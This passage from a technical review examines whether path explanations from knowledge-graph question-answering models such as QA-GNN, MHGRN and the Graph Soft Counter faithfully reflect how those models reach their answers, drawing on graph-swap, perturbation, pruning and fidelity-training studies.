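| After training | The trained model gets about as many answers right with any graph | The trained model depends on its graph, or the mismatch disrupts it |

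The retrained test is therefore more informative about the modified systems than about the originals. QA-GNN with a frozen text encoder scores 30.46% with the right graphs and 19.50% with the wrong ones. It must be using the right graphs, because a model that ignored them could do no better than the one trained on wrong graphs.

Swapping graphs after training would be a better test of the original systems, but Aglionby and Teufel report no such experiment. It would be useful to record individual answers as well as accuracy, because a swap could change many of the model's answers even if its accuracy stayed at, say, 70%.

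Zhai and Zubiaga (2023), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the text encoder's contribution from trained models instead of swapping the graphs. The graph side alone gave the same answer as the full model on 51.0% of the CommonsenseQA test questions for MHGRN and 40.7% for GreaseLM. Some of the disagreement may come from the removal itself, since neither model had been trained to work without text.

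### The cost of the repairs

Aglionby and Teufel recommend removing the text embedding from the final scorer and, for QA-GNN, also freezing the text encoder. With these changes, accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls from 70.26% to 30.46% for QA-GNN and from 69.71% to 24.66% for MHGRN. On OpenBookQA, both models lose more than 20 points. Aglionby and Teufel accept that the loss is substantial but argue that faithful explanations are particularly valuable. They leave open how to combine such explanations with reasonable accuracy.

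A repaired model is also a new model. Its paths may describe how it gets 30% of the answers right, but they do not explain the answers of the original model, which gets 70% right.

The loss on CommonsenseQA is partly due to the graphs. Aglionby and Teufel suggest that the subgraphs contain little useful information for this dataset, since MHGRN scores barely above chance on it but does better on OpenBookQA. This fits how Talmor and colleagues wrote the questions, in which four of the five candidates have the same ConceptNet relation to the main concept. The repaired QA-GNN still gains 11 points from the subgraphs, so they are of some use.

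*Selective contrastive explanations using knowledge graphs for commonsense question answering*, a 2025 Cambridge thesis supervised by Teufel, studies this problem using school science questions. Choosing the facts for the graph more carefully raised accuracy by up to 39% compared with the standard method. The thesis also compares faithful explanations from two models with explanations that people built from the same kind of facts. The normalised edit distance between them averaged 0.81, where 0 means identical graphs, so the models used quite different facts from people. The human annotators did not agree closely with each other either about which facts an explanation needs (kappa = 0.34).

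Even a repaired model needs a reliable way to extract the explanation. The swap test can show that a model uses its graph, but not that it uses the path with the highest attention weights. A model that only counted edges would also do worse with the wrong graph, and *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reports that a simple counter outperformed the existing graph encoders on both datasets. Aglionby and Teufel did not test the attention-based explanations. They recommend methods designed to be faithful. They warn that their test is only a proxy, so their conclusions may be too strong or too weak for some versions, and that they examined only two models.

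### AMR systems with a text encoder

The incompleteness argument applies directly to Lim and colleagues' system, which also combines two embeddings but takes its paths only from the graph encoder.

Aglionby and Teufel did not run the swap test on AMR graphs. A model trained on swapped graphs can learn to ignore them, so it should do about as well as the text encoder alone. Training on swapped graphs would therefore probably lower accuracy by about as much as the original graphs raised it, which was about two points for BERT-base and less than one for ELECTRA-base. The effect of swapping the graphs after training is harder to predict. Oh and colleagues' attack on the questions gives some reason to expect a larger effect, because their graph model lost far fewer correct answers than BERT did.

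An AMR graph also differs from a ConceptNet subgraph in that it restates the question, so the text encoder already has most of the same information and the model can more easily do without the graph. But AMR can represent negation and who does what to whom, which QA-GNN has to get from its context node. A graph encoder for AMR therefore needs the text embedding less. The encoder that Lim and colleagues describe doesn't receive that embedding at all, so the text can't leak into the graph embedding as it does in QA-GNN.

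However, removing the text embedding from the final layer would not work in their system. If the candidates enter only through the text encoder, as the published description suggests, all five would get the same score and accuracy would be 20%. A repaired version would need a separate graph for each candidate. Each graph could be built by replacing amr-unknown with the candidate and attaching ConceptNet facts about that candidate.

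Swapping graphs would be harder to interpret for AMR-SG, because another question's graph would also change the facts that RoBERTa reads. The GK reasoner has no text encoder that could choose an answer independently of the proof, but ARGOS can do so through its language model's majority answers.

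## Falsifying the graph, or reducing it to edge counts

Aglionby and Teufel trained their models on the wrong graphs, so the models could learn to ignore the graphs. Earlier, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained models on the real ConceptNet, froze them so that they could learn nothing more, and then altered every edge. A frozen model that relies on the facts in its graph should do worse when those facts are false.

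The models were MHGRN and a simpler network that also pools paths by attention, both with BERT-base as the text encoder. The graphs again came from ConceptNet and contained no AMR.

### Five ways to falsify ConceptNet

Four of the alterations are simple. The last column gives an invented example of what each might do to the edge (child, AtLocation, classroom):

| Alteration | What happens to an edge | Possible result |
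|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping | It exchanges relations with another random edge | (child, UsedFor, classroom) |
| Relation replacement | It gets the relation that a scoring model finds least likely | (child, Causes, classroom) |
| Edge rewiring | One end moves to a concept that had no link to the other end | (child, AtLocation, volcano) |
| Edge deletion | It disappears, and only 10 edges remain in all of ConceptNet | no edge |

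The fifth alteration trains a program to look for a graph full of implausible facts with which the frozen model still answers correctly. The program picks a random concept, then one of its edges, then a new relation from a shortlist of the least plausible ones. It receives a reward when the model's probabilities come close to the right answers, and over many trials it learns which replacements bring the highest reward.

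To measure how far an altered graph has moved from the real one, Raman and colleagues use a model that scores how likely a triple is to belong to ConceptNet, from 0 to 1. The similarity of the altered graph is the average score of its edges:

```
similarity = (s(edge 1) + s(edge 2) + ... + s(edge n)) / n
```

If three altered edges score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.5. The real ConceptNet gets 0.940 because the scoring model gives some genuine edges scores below 1.

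This measure does not reliably detect missing edges. The similarity is still 0.933 after nearly every edge is deleted, because the average covers only the remaining edges, which are all genuine. The two alterations that choose implausible relations score low by design, because the same scoring model is used to help choose those relations.

### What the frozen models lost

These are the results for MHGRN, averaged over three runs. The similarities are those for CommonsenseQA.

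| Input to MHGRN | Similarity | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ConceptNet | 0.940 | 57.21 | 68.00 |
| Relations swapped | 0.831 | 53.42 | 67.30 |
| Relations replaced | 0.329 | 52.22 | 67.60 |
| Edges rewired | 0.505 | 52.22 | 67.00 |
| Edges deleted | 0.933 | 51.00 | 67.60 |
| Relations replaced by the learned program | 0.314 | 55.52 | 67.70 |
| Zeros in place of the graph embedding | none | 53.99 | 66.40 |
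| No graph, BERT alone | none | 53.41 | 62.00 |

On CommonsenseQA, the real graph raised accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 47 of the 1,241 questions. Each of the simple alterations removed the entire gain, so the trained model did depend on its graph. Swapping is the most informative of the four because it leaves every connection in place, and the scoring model still rates most edges as plausible. MHGRN lost the gain anyway, so it must have used the information about which relation belongs to which edge.

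Deletion lowered accuracy to 2.4 points below that of BERT alone. Losing helpful facts can't explain the drop below BERT's accuracy. MHGRN was not trained on graphs this empty, and they apparently disrupted it. Disruption is probably a smaller factor in the other three cases, where accuracy was close to the 53.99% that MHGRN reached when zeros replaced the graph embedding.

None of this contradicts the swap test, because Aglionby and Teufel retrained their models on the wrong graphs. They also used RoBERTa-large, a much stronger text encoder, which left less for the graph to add.

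On OpenBookQA, by contrast, the real graph seemed to add six points, or 30 of the 500 questions, yet the simple alterations reduced the number of correct answers by only two to five. MHGRN still scored 67.60% with almost every edge removed. It scored 66.40% with zeros in place of the graph embedding, so about 22 of the 30 extra answers did not depend on the graph. They may come from a difference in how the text encoder trained alongside a graph encoder, or from ordinary variation between runs. Either way, a gain over the text encoder alone is poor evidence that a model uses its graph. The same doubt applies to the large OpenBookQA gains that Oh and colleagues reported for their AMR system.

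### A graph that suits the model

With the learned alteration, MHGRN kept just over half of its gain on CommonsenseQA, about 26 of the 47 questions, although this graph had the lowest similarity of all. Raman and colleagues report that the advantage over simple relation replacement is statistically significant. When they altered only part of the graph, simple replacement eliminated the gain once it reached 60% of the edges, while with the learned alteration MHGRN outperformed BERT alone at every level. In their talk slides, they conclude that such models do not use graphs in a way that makes sense to people.

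However, MHGRN tolerated nonsense that a program had selected for it, but arbitrary nonsense eliminated the whole gain. The program's search resembles Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights, except that a single altered graph had to work for all the questions, which is harder to achieve by exploiting quirks of individual examples.

The program's reward also depended on the right answers, so the altered graph can carry information about them. If MHGRN has learned to favour candidates joined to the question by a NotDesires edge, the program can use that label wherever it leads the model to the right candidate, even though the resulting edge is false as a statement about the world. A graph can therefore be useful to the model but make no sense to people, and a path explanation drawn from it would have the same problem.

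Raman and colleagues found that some replacements happened to correct wrong relations in ConceptNet. They give this as one reason why altered graphs occasionally outperformed the original.

They ran the same experiment on systems that recommend films and music. RippleNet, which recommends films from a graph of facts about them, scored 97.46 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality with the real graph and 97.45 with implausible relations. Rewiring the edges lowered the score to 93.42, and deleting them lowered it to 90.22, slightly worse than having no graph. The score therefore depended on which things were connected but barely on how they were related. If RippleNet explained a recommendation by a path through the graph, the relation names on the edges would add nothing to a faithful account.

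### How people rated the paths

Raman and colleagues also asked people about MHGRN's explanations. For each dataset and each of two graphs, the real one and the one from the learned program, they took 30 questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. For every candidate answer, they extracted the path with the highest attention weight. Three people rated each path for readability, meaning whether it makes sense, and for usability, meaning whether it is relevant to the question and the candidate. A majority vote settled the rating. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

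| Graph | Dataset | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | CommonsenseQA | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| Altered | CommonsenseQA | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| Real | OpenBookQA | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| Altered | OpenBookQA | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One of the questions is about James, who chose not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal, and asks what type of cards he chose instead. The two graphs gave these paths:

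```
real graph:     PRINT → Antonym → HANDWRITTEN
altered graph:  PRINT → NotDesires → HANDWRITTEN
```

The raters found the first path readable and usable, and scored the second path zero on both measures. The paper reports a usability score of 2.0 for the first path, but the scale ends at 1, so either the number is a misprint or the raters used a wider scale than the one used for the averages.

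Most paths from the real graph were much worse than this one. On CommonsenseQA, people found the real paths hardly more readable than the altered ones, and slightly less usable. This weakens the contrast between a sensible graph and a senseless one, at least for the paths that users would see. Raman and colleagues suggest that because CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet, even an altered piece of ConceptNet tends to share some content with the question.

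The ratings are rough, since agreement between the raters was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of paths may also have lowered the usability scores. Four of the five candidates for a CommonsenseQA question are wrong, and a path that leads to a wrong answer is unlikely to seem relevant. If the averages include those paths, 0.081 understates how good the explanations of the chosen answers were.

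Raman and colleagues say that MHGRN successfully used all the paths in the study, but a correct answer doesn't show that it did. MHGRN answered about 710 of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and BERT alone answered about 663, so in a typical sample of 30 correct answers, the graph would account for a net of about two. Some of the paths that people found useless may also have been useless to the model. The study measures plausibility and shows that users can't expect much of it from the highest-weighted path, but it doesn't settle whether the paths are faithful.

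### Pruning the graph networks

The altered graphs show that a model can depend on ConceptNet, but not how the model uses it. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the simplest computation that would do the same job as a graph neural network (GNN). They first pruned KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN to find out which parts were unnecessary.

The pruning method adds random noise to each weight during training and rewards the network for tolerating as much of it as possible. If a weight can tolerate so much noise that its value no longer matters, the method sets it to zero. The share of weights that survive in a layer indicates how much the network relies on that layer. None of the three networks lost accuracy after pruning, and MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 71.11% to 72.66%.

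In all three, nearly all the weights that process the initial concept vectors disappeared. These vectors identify the concept each node stands for, such as classroom or volcano. In QA-GNN, most of the weights that compute attention disappeared too. The weights that process edge types survived in larger numbers. An edge's type consists of its relation and the types of the two nodes it joins (question concept, answer concept, other concept or context node).

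If QA-GNN can be equally accurate with few of the weights that compute attention, and with almost no information about which concepts it connects, a path that follows its highest attention weights probably doesn't show anything its accuracy depends on. But the pruning, like the graph swapping, took place during training, so the original QA-GNN may have used more of those weights and that information.

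### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues then built a graph encoder, the Graph Soft Counter, with only the parts that had survived. It has no concept vectors or attention. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each type of edge and adds these numbers up. With four node types and 38 relations, counting the two directions separately, there are at most 4 × 38 × 4 = 608 such numbers. A very small network learns them, and a table could replace it after training.

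The addition has two rounds, and all nodes start at 0. In each round, each edge's value becomes its own number plus the current value of its source node, and each node's value then becomes the sum of its incoming edges' values. The graph's score for the candidate is the value of the context node after the second round.

In this hypothetical example, the question is where a child sits at a desk, the candidate answer is "schoolroom", and the graph has these four edges. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the edges from the context node back to the concepts.

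| Edge | Its number |
|---|---|
| child → schoolroom (AtLocation) | 0.3 |
| schoolroom → child (AtLocation, reversed) | 0.4 |
| child → context node | 0.1 |
| schoolroom → context node | 0.2 |

1. In the first round, child receives 0.4 from schoolroom, and schoolroom receives 0.3 from child. The context node receives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.
2. In the second round, the edge from child to the context node takes its own 0.1 plus child's 0.4, which makes 0.5. The edge from schoolroom takes 0.2 + 0.3, also 0.5.
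3. The context node adds these up and ends at 1.0.

The result is simply 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2. This is no accident of the example. The most accurate version of the counter uses only concepts that occur in the question or the candidate, and each of these has one edge to the context node. Every edge in the graph therefore contributes its number exactly once, and the whole computation reduces to a weighted count:

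```
graph score = sum over edge types of
              (number for the type × how many edges have that type)

total score = text score + graph score
```

This formula doesn't use the names of the concepts. If the candidate patio had four edges of the same types, its graph score would also be 1.0. Because every number is positive, every edge adds to a candidate's score. Even an Antonym edge does, though by a different amount.

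Wang and colleagues call the counter highly interpretable because one can print the value of every edge, and they list the 30 edge types with the largest values as those that can contribute most to the score. But the nine largest values, from 0.35 to 0.96, all belong to edges between two question concepts. The question is the same for every candidate, so these edges add the same amount to each score and don't affect the ranking, except where a candidate repeats one of the question's concepts. Among edges that can separate the candidates, the largest value is 0.31, for an "is" edge from an answer concept to a question concept.

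AtLocation edges between the question and the candidate are not on the list, so their numbers must be below 0.04. That would make sense for CommonsenseQA, where several candidates often have the same AtLocation link to the main concept. The low numbers also mean that the counter barely uses the edge type that appears most often in the published path explanations.

### How well counting works

Wang and colleagues compared the counter with the published results of the graph networks, all using RoBERTa-large as the text encoder. They also tried a simpler version, the hard counter, which counts how often each edge type occurs and passes the counts to a small network.

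| Graph encoder | Learned weights | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | not reported |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Hard counter | not reported | 74.13 | not reported |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.48 | 70.33 |

The Graph Soft Counter has about a thousandth as many learned weights as QA-GNN but scores higher on both datasets. Its lead is larger with AristoRoBERTa on OpenBookQA, where it scores 86.67% to QA-GNN's 82.77%. According to the authors' slides, *GNN is a Counter?* also found that the counter outperformed other graph networks on MetaQA, a set of questions about films.

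It is less certain that the counter is better than QA-GNN. It leads on CommonsenseQA by about 13 questions, but QA-GNN's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.92 points, or 11 questions, and on the official test set the two systems were one question apart. The counter's lead on OpenBookQA depends on a correction. Yasunaga and colleagues had reported 70.53% for QA-GNN, which would put it slightly ahead, but Wang and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the best version of the model by its test results, and recalculated it as 67.80%. Even a tie would support the argument about reasoning, because if a weighted count does as well as a network that could in principle follow chains of facts, the network's score is no evidence that it follows them.

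Counting may work partly because of how people wrote the questions. For each CommonsenseQA question, a worker made up one candidate answer, and the other four came from ConceptNet. The made-up candidate probably has fewer links to the question's concepts, so a model could often rule it out by counting links alone. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but could have by checking how often each model chose the made-up candidate.

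### Equal scores and equal computation

Wang and colleagues suggest that existing graph networks may only count edges, based on which questions the systems answer correctly. Their counting model shares the most correct answers with another run of itself, then with QA-GNN, MHGRN and RoBERTa alone, in that order. But this is also the order of their accuracy, and more accurate models would share more correct answers even if they worked differently. If the models' correct answers were statistically independent, the counting model would share about 55% with QA-GNN and 51% with RoBERTa, which gives the same ranking. The observed overlaps can't show that two models work alike until they are compared with such a baseline.

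*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a related task, shows the risk of inferring too much from equal scores. It examines systems that answer formal queries over incomplete knowledge graphs, such as where the team that Aaron Judge plays for is located. The study's simple method ignores which player the query names, counts the paths from all players through teams to places, and ranks the places by the count. On one dataset, this method scored 3.9 out of 100 on three-step queries, and a neural system called QTO scored 3.8.

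Yet Brunink and colleagues found that the two kinds of system shared few top answers on complex queries, so the neural systems were not just counting paths indirectly. The neural systems were also clearly better on single-step queries. QA-GNN and the Graph Soft Counter could likewise reach similar accuracy by different means. Yasunaga and colleagues argue that graph networks are suited to running logical queries, such as finding the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup, and report that QA-GNN did much better on such queries than a language model alone. However, they did not compare it with a counter, and CommonsenseQA may seldom require such queries.

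The two experiments on ConceptNet are more compatible than they first appear. MHGRN needs the right graph on CommonsenseQA, but so would a model that only counted the edges of each type, because swapping, replacing, rewiring and deleting edges all change those counts. The learned alteration could also keep such a model accurate, if the absurd relations it introduces produce counts that favour the right candidates.

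One could test directly whether MHGRN only counts edges by freezing a trained model and giving each node the vector of a random other concept, while leaving the relations and node types unchanged. If the model only counts edges, its answers should all stay the same. Raman and colleagues ran a similar test when they randomised the vectors, which lowered MHGRN to 54.03% on CommonsenseQA, but they also randomised the relations, so the drop can't be traced to the concepts.

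Large language models that read the facts as text do seem to need the concepts. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* reports a 2024 experiment of this kind on factual questions.

In that experiment, replacing random concepts with wrong ones lowered accuracy more than deleting them did, and ChatGPT lost more accuracy than two smaller models. Replacement doesn't change the number of edges or their relations, so it would not have affected a model that only counted them. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) describes a related test in which language models propose scientific hypotheses from a graph of facts. Removing facts about the outcome in question often changed the proposals more than removing facts that kept the graph connected, so a fact's content often mattered more than its position.

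### What a path means to a counter

For the Graph Soft Counter itself, a faithful explanation is easy to write. It lists the edge types with their counts and values, next to the text encoder's score. For the schoolroom example, the list would read "one AtLocation edge, 0.3; the same edge reversed, 0.4; two edges to the context node, 0.3". Like the message about the candidate with the most letters, this is accurate, but few people would accept it as a reason. The list also covers only the graph's share of the score.

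A path would misdescribe the same computation. In MHGRN's path from child through classroom to schoolroom, the second fact matters to a reader only because the first leads to it. In a weighted count, each edge adds its number whether or not the other is present, and two edges in unrelated parts of the graph would add just as much as two that meet at classroom. Even if every edge in the path did raise the score, the reader would be wrong to think that the model had linked them into an argument.

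Neither group tested AMR graphs, where counting alone would lose even more information. The graphs for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same concepts, and each has one ARG0 edge and one ARG1 edge. A counter that ignores which concept is at the end of each edge would give both sentences the same score, although the roles exist mainly to tell such sentences apart. Pairs of questions that differ only in this way would be a good test of whether an AMR graph encoder does more than count.

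## Measuring the graph's effect and training models to use it

Falsifying all of ConceptNet shows how much a model depends on its graphs overall, but not which questions the graphs helped with or which facts mattered. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured the graph's effect on individual questions, then used the measurements to train new models. Their graphs also came from ConceptNet and contained no AMR. They used three graph encoders, MHGRN and two that work with whole paths (PathGen and RN), and paired each with both BERT-base and RoBERTa-large as text encoders.

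### Does the graph help with this question?

The coarse measure compares two separately trained models, one with a graph encoder and one with only the text encoder. A graph is useful if it raises the probability of the right answer or lowers that of a wrong one:

```
right candidate:  coarse score = p(with graph) − p(text only)
wrong candidate:  coarse score = p(text only) − p(with graph)
```

One question is how James found playing the violin in his spare time, and the correct answer is "relaxing". If the text-only model gives "relaxing" a probability of 0.45 and the graph model gives it 0.60, the graph for that answer scores 0.15. If a wrong candidate's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.30, its graph scores −0.05. Chan and colleagues label a graph useful if its score is above 0.01.

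With BERT and PathGen, the graph model answered 56.65% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly and the text-only model 55.44%, a net gain of 15 questions. On about 249 questions only one of the two models was right, and on 117 of those it was the text-only model. Two text-only models with different random seeds would also disagree on many questions, so some graphs were probably labeled "useful" by luck. Chan and colleagues don't report how often such models disagree.

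They also tried using a single model and replacing its graph embedding with zeros. The resulting scores worked less well as training targets. They attribute this to the zeros containing no information about how a model without a graph would answer. However, a comparison within one model is closer to a faithful explanation, because it concerns the model that gave the answer.

### Which nodes and paths help?

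The fine measures score the parts of a graph, which are nodes for MHGRN and paths for the other two encoders. One method removes a part u and runs the model again. The other multiplies each number in the vector of u by the gradient, which is how fast the candidate's probability p would change if that number changed slightly:

```
removal:   score(u) = p(graph) − p(graph without u)
gradient:  score(u) = u₁ × (slope of p in u₁) + u₂ × (slope of p in u₂) + ...
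```

For wrong candidates, the sign is reversed in both.

For the question "Where can you find a bar before traveling a long distance?", the path from bar by AtLocation to airport was among the useful ones. If removing it lowered the probability of "airport" from 0.70 to 0.55, its removal score would be 0.15. For the gradient score, suppose a node's vector is (2, −1) and the slopes are 0.05 and 0.02. The node's score is then 2 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.08. A path's gradient score is the sum of the scores of its concepts and relations.

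The method labelled a path from travel through "x" to airport as not useful. The x is a placeholder because PathGen and RN do not use the middle concept of a two-step path.

The two methods can disagree widely when a model is confident. Suppose there are two candidates and a single path adds 5 to the score of the right one, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.993. The removal score is 0.493. The gradient score is only about 0.03, because a gradient measures the effect of small changes to the path's vector, and at 0.993 these barely change the probability. The gradient method can therefore give a low score to a fact that decided the answer.

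Removal is much slower because it needs one run with the full graph and one with each part removed. MHGRN's graphs averaged more than 120 nodes, so scoring all five candidates for the 8,500 training questions would take over five million runs.

### From scores to training targets

The scores depend on knowing the right answer, so a model can't compute them for a new question. SalKG therefore trains models to predict them. It adds a second term to the usual training error, which penalises a model for failing to match the labels from the training questions. There are three versions:

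- The coarse version trains a separate network to estimate y, the probability that the graph is useful, and mixes the two models' outputs accordingly. If y is 0.8 and the models give 0.60 with the graph and 0.45 without it, the result is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.57.
- The fine version labels the top-scoring 10% of nodes or paths as useful and trains the attention weights to concentrate on them.
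- The hybrid version mixes the fine version with the text-only model.

The next table compares the best SalKG version with the best ordinary model, whether text-only, graph or an average of the two. CODAH is a set of sentence-completion questions that people wrote to be difficult for machines.

| Dataset | Combinations of encoders | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gains with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
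| CommonsenseQA | 6 | 0.49 to 2.76 | 1 |
| OpenBookQA | 3 | 0.35 to 1.89 | 1 |
| CODAH | 2 | 0.74 to 1.71 | 0 |

All 11 gains are positive, which is some evidence that the method works, but choosing the best of three versions favours SalKG. The largest gain is about 34 more questions answered correctly, and the smallest is fewer than two.

The fine version, the one most relevant to path explanations, usually did worse than the ordinary graph model. On OpenBookQA with PathGen, accuracy fell from 68.40% to 51.51%. Chan and colleagues trained other models with randomly chosen nodes or paths as the targets, and these models scored higher than the fine version in four of the 11 combinations. They think the fine version overfits because it has to focus on particular facts even when the whole graph is useless. The 10% quota makes this worse, since every graph has some "useful" parts by definition.

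The coarse version did better, but it depends less on the facts in the graph. With RoBERTa and MHGRN it scored 73.64%, compared with 69.65% for text alone. After Chan and colleagues shuffled the relation labels in ConceptNet, it still scored 72.53%, while the ordinary graph model fell from 73.14% to 67.41%. Most of the coarse version's advantage over text alone therefore seems to come from combining two models, regardless of whether the relation labels are correct.

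Even where training on the labels helps, the resulting attention weights are not necessarily faithful. Chan and colleagues computed the labels from an earlier model that they had trained and frozen. The new model learns to attend to the facts that affected the earlier model's answers, but its own answers might not depend on them in the same way. Testing this would require removing those facts from the new model's graph and checking whether its answer changes.

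### Useful to the model, but not to people

Chan and colleagues asked people to rate graphs from a model that combines RoBERTa with PathGen. In the first study, ten raters saw three random paths from each of 46 graphs. Of these graphs, 23 were high-saliency, meaning the coarse measure had labelled them useful, and 23 were low-saliency. The raters scored each path from 0 to 2 for how well it supported the model's answer. The high-saliency graphs averaged 0.929 and the low-saliency graphs 0.935.

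People saw no difference between the graphs that the measure separated. This counts against the plausibility of the coarse labels but not their faithfulness, because a coarse score is the difference between two probabilities, which a person can't work out from reading three paths. Chan and colleagues say they don't claim their explanations are plausible.

The study is weak even as a test of plausibility. A graph can contain hundreds of paths, and three chosen at random may not include the ones that mattered. The ratings also measure something different from the scores. Chan and colleagues apparently sampled graphs from both right and wrong candidates, and for a wrong candidate, a high score means that the graph made the model less confident in it. One should not expect such a graph to support the model's answer well.

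The second study avoids the sampling problem, because people rated the specific paths with the highest, median and lowest fine scores for the model's chosen answer:

| Path | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1.298 | 0.884 |
| Median score | 1.320 | 1.124 |
| Lowest score | 1.182 | 0.938 |

People rated the highest-scoring paths slightly above the lowest-scoring ones when the model was right, and below them when it was wrong. That would make sense if the study used the scores as defined, because the sign reversal gives the highest score to the path that most weakened the wrong answer. But the differences are small compared with the spread of the ratings, and the raters agreed little with each other (kappa = 0.13, compared with 0.21 in the first study).

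Chan and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they improve a model's performance. That is a reasonable test of a training signal, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. An explanation used as a training label could improve performance because it correlates with the right answer, even if it misdescribes the model it came from.

### Training the graph encoder to agree with the whole model

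SalKG changes which parts of the graph the model attends to. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai and Zubiaga, 2023) instead trains the graph side to give the same answers as the whole model. This work builds on their test of removing the text encoder's contribution from trained models, and again uses ConceptNet graphs.

Their first measure, fidelity, is the share of questions on which the full model and the graph side alone choose the same answer. The second, which they call consistency, also compares how probable each finds the candidates. With P for the full model's probabilities, Q for the graph side's, and A for the average of the two, it is:

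```
divergence = ½ KL(P, A) + ½ KL(Q, A)
KL(P, A)   = sum over candidates of  P × ln(P / A)
```

Suppose there are two candidates, and the full model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the graph side gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both score the first candidate higher, so they agree fully by the first measure. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is about 0.06. It would be 0 if the two sets of probabilities were identical.

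During training, the method runs each question through the model with and without the text encoder's contribution, and adds this divergence to the usual error. These are the results on the test questions:

| Model and dataset | Fidelity before (%) | Fidelity after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, CommonsenseQA | 39.8 | 98.7 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| GreaseLM, CommonsenseQA | 40.7 | 98.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
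| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 51.0 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| QA-GNN, OpenBookQA | 45.5 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 80.0 |
| GreaseLM, OpenBookQA | 62.7 | 99.6 | 71.6 | 82.4 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 73.0 | 97.4 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The paper's text gives QA-GNN's initial fidelity on CommonsenseQA as 75.7%, but the 39.8% here matches the gain of 58.9 points that it reports.

Unlike the architectural repairs that Aglionby and Teufel proposed, this training did not lower accuracy on CommonsenseQA, and it raised two of the three OpenBookQA scores by about ten points. The graph side does so well that it raises a question about where it gets its information. If the graph side gives the same answer as QA-GNN on 98.7% of the questions, and QA-GNN is right on 73.4%, the graph side alone must be right on at least 72.1%. Aglionby and Teufel's repaired QA-GNN, which also had to work from ConceptNet subgraphs, was right on only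 30.46%.

Zhai and Zubiaga's appendix suggests a possible reason. It describes the initial node vectors as coming from RoBERTa-large after it has processed the question and the candidate, and the fidelity test leaves these vectors in place. If that description is accurate, the "graph side" still has information from the text, and much of the agreement could be between two parts of the model that both rely on RoBERTa's encoding of the question. Running the trained model with the same node vectors but another question's edges would show how much the edges contribute.

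### The same answer for different reasons

Even without such a leak, agreement would not show that the graph caused the answer. Suppose a model adds a text score and a graph score for each candidate:

| Candidate | Text score | Graph score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolroom | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Patio | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph side alone and the full model both choose schoolroom, so fidelity is perfect. But if the graph favoured patio by 1 instead, the totals would be 5 for schoolroom and 1 for patio, and the model would still choose schoolroom. The text determined the answer, and the graph's choice only happened to match it. Training for agreement rewards this outcome as much as one in which the graph determines the answer.

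Zhai and Zubiaga make a similar point against other explanation methods, saying that the same outcome can have different causes. Their own fidelity measure has the same weakness. High fidelity shows that the graph side is enough to reproduce the answer, but testing whether the answer depends on the graph requires changing the graph while keeping the text fixed.

One experiment of that kind masked more and more of the nodes in the last layer of the graph encoder. Masking a tenth of them barely changed the original QA-GNN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA but lowered the newly trained model's by about ten points. Masking the nodes with the highest attention weights also reduced accuracy more than masking random nodes. Compared with the fidelity scores, these results are better evidence that the training made the model depend on its graph side and that its attention weights give some indication of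 which nodes matter.

The experiment still doesn't validate a particular path, because the curves show average accuracy over all questions and masking a node also removes whatever its vector contains about the text. Zhai and Zubiaga did not mask random nodes in the original models, so the experiment can't show whether training made the attention weights more informative or only made the model more sensitive to missing nodes. The trained model's explanations therefore agree with its answers by design, but they can be called causal only to the extent that tests like this one show an effect on those answers.

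### Graphs that guide a written explanation

A graph can also help a model write its explanation in ordinary sentences. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes G-Tex, which uses a graph of words from the input rather than AMR or ConceptNet. A first model learns to answer the questions, and its attention weights determine which words or pairs of words are important. G-Tex connects these in a graph and feeds the graph through a graph layer into a second model, which writes both an answer and an explanation.

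Yuan and colleagues test the explanations by making 16 altered versions of each question, each with a random adjective inserted before a noun. If the adjective changes the answer, the new explanation should mention it, and they count the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't.

One of the datasets is ComVE, in which the model decides which of two statements contradicts common sense. With T5-large as the language model and single words as the highlights, G-Tex reduced the share of unfaithful cases among all questions from 68.96% to 57.48%. Among the questions whose answers changed, however, the share only fell from 92.37% to 90.53%, so when an adjective changed the answer, the explanation still usually left it out. By these figures, the answer changed for about 75% of the questions without G-Tex and 63% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from adjectives changing fewer answers.

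On ECQA, which adds written explanations to CommonsenseQA, the best version of G-Tex reduced the share of all questions with unfaithful explanations from 24.80% to 21.18%. With BART-large in place of T5, every method, including G-Tex, scored 100% unfaithful.

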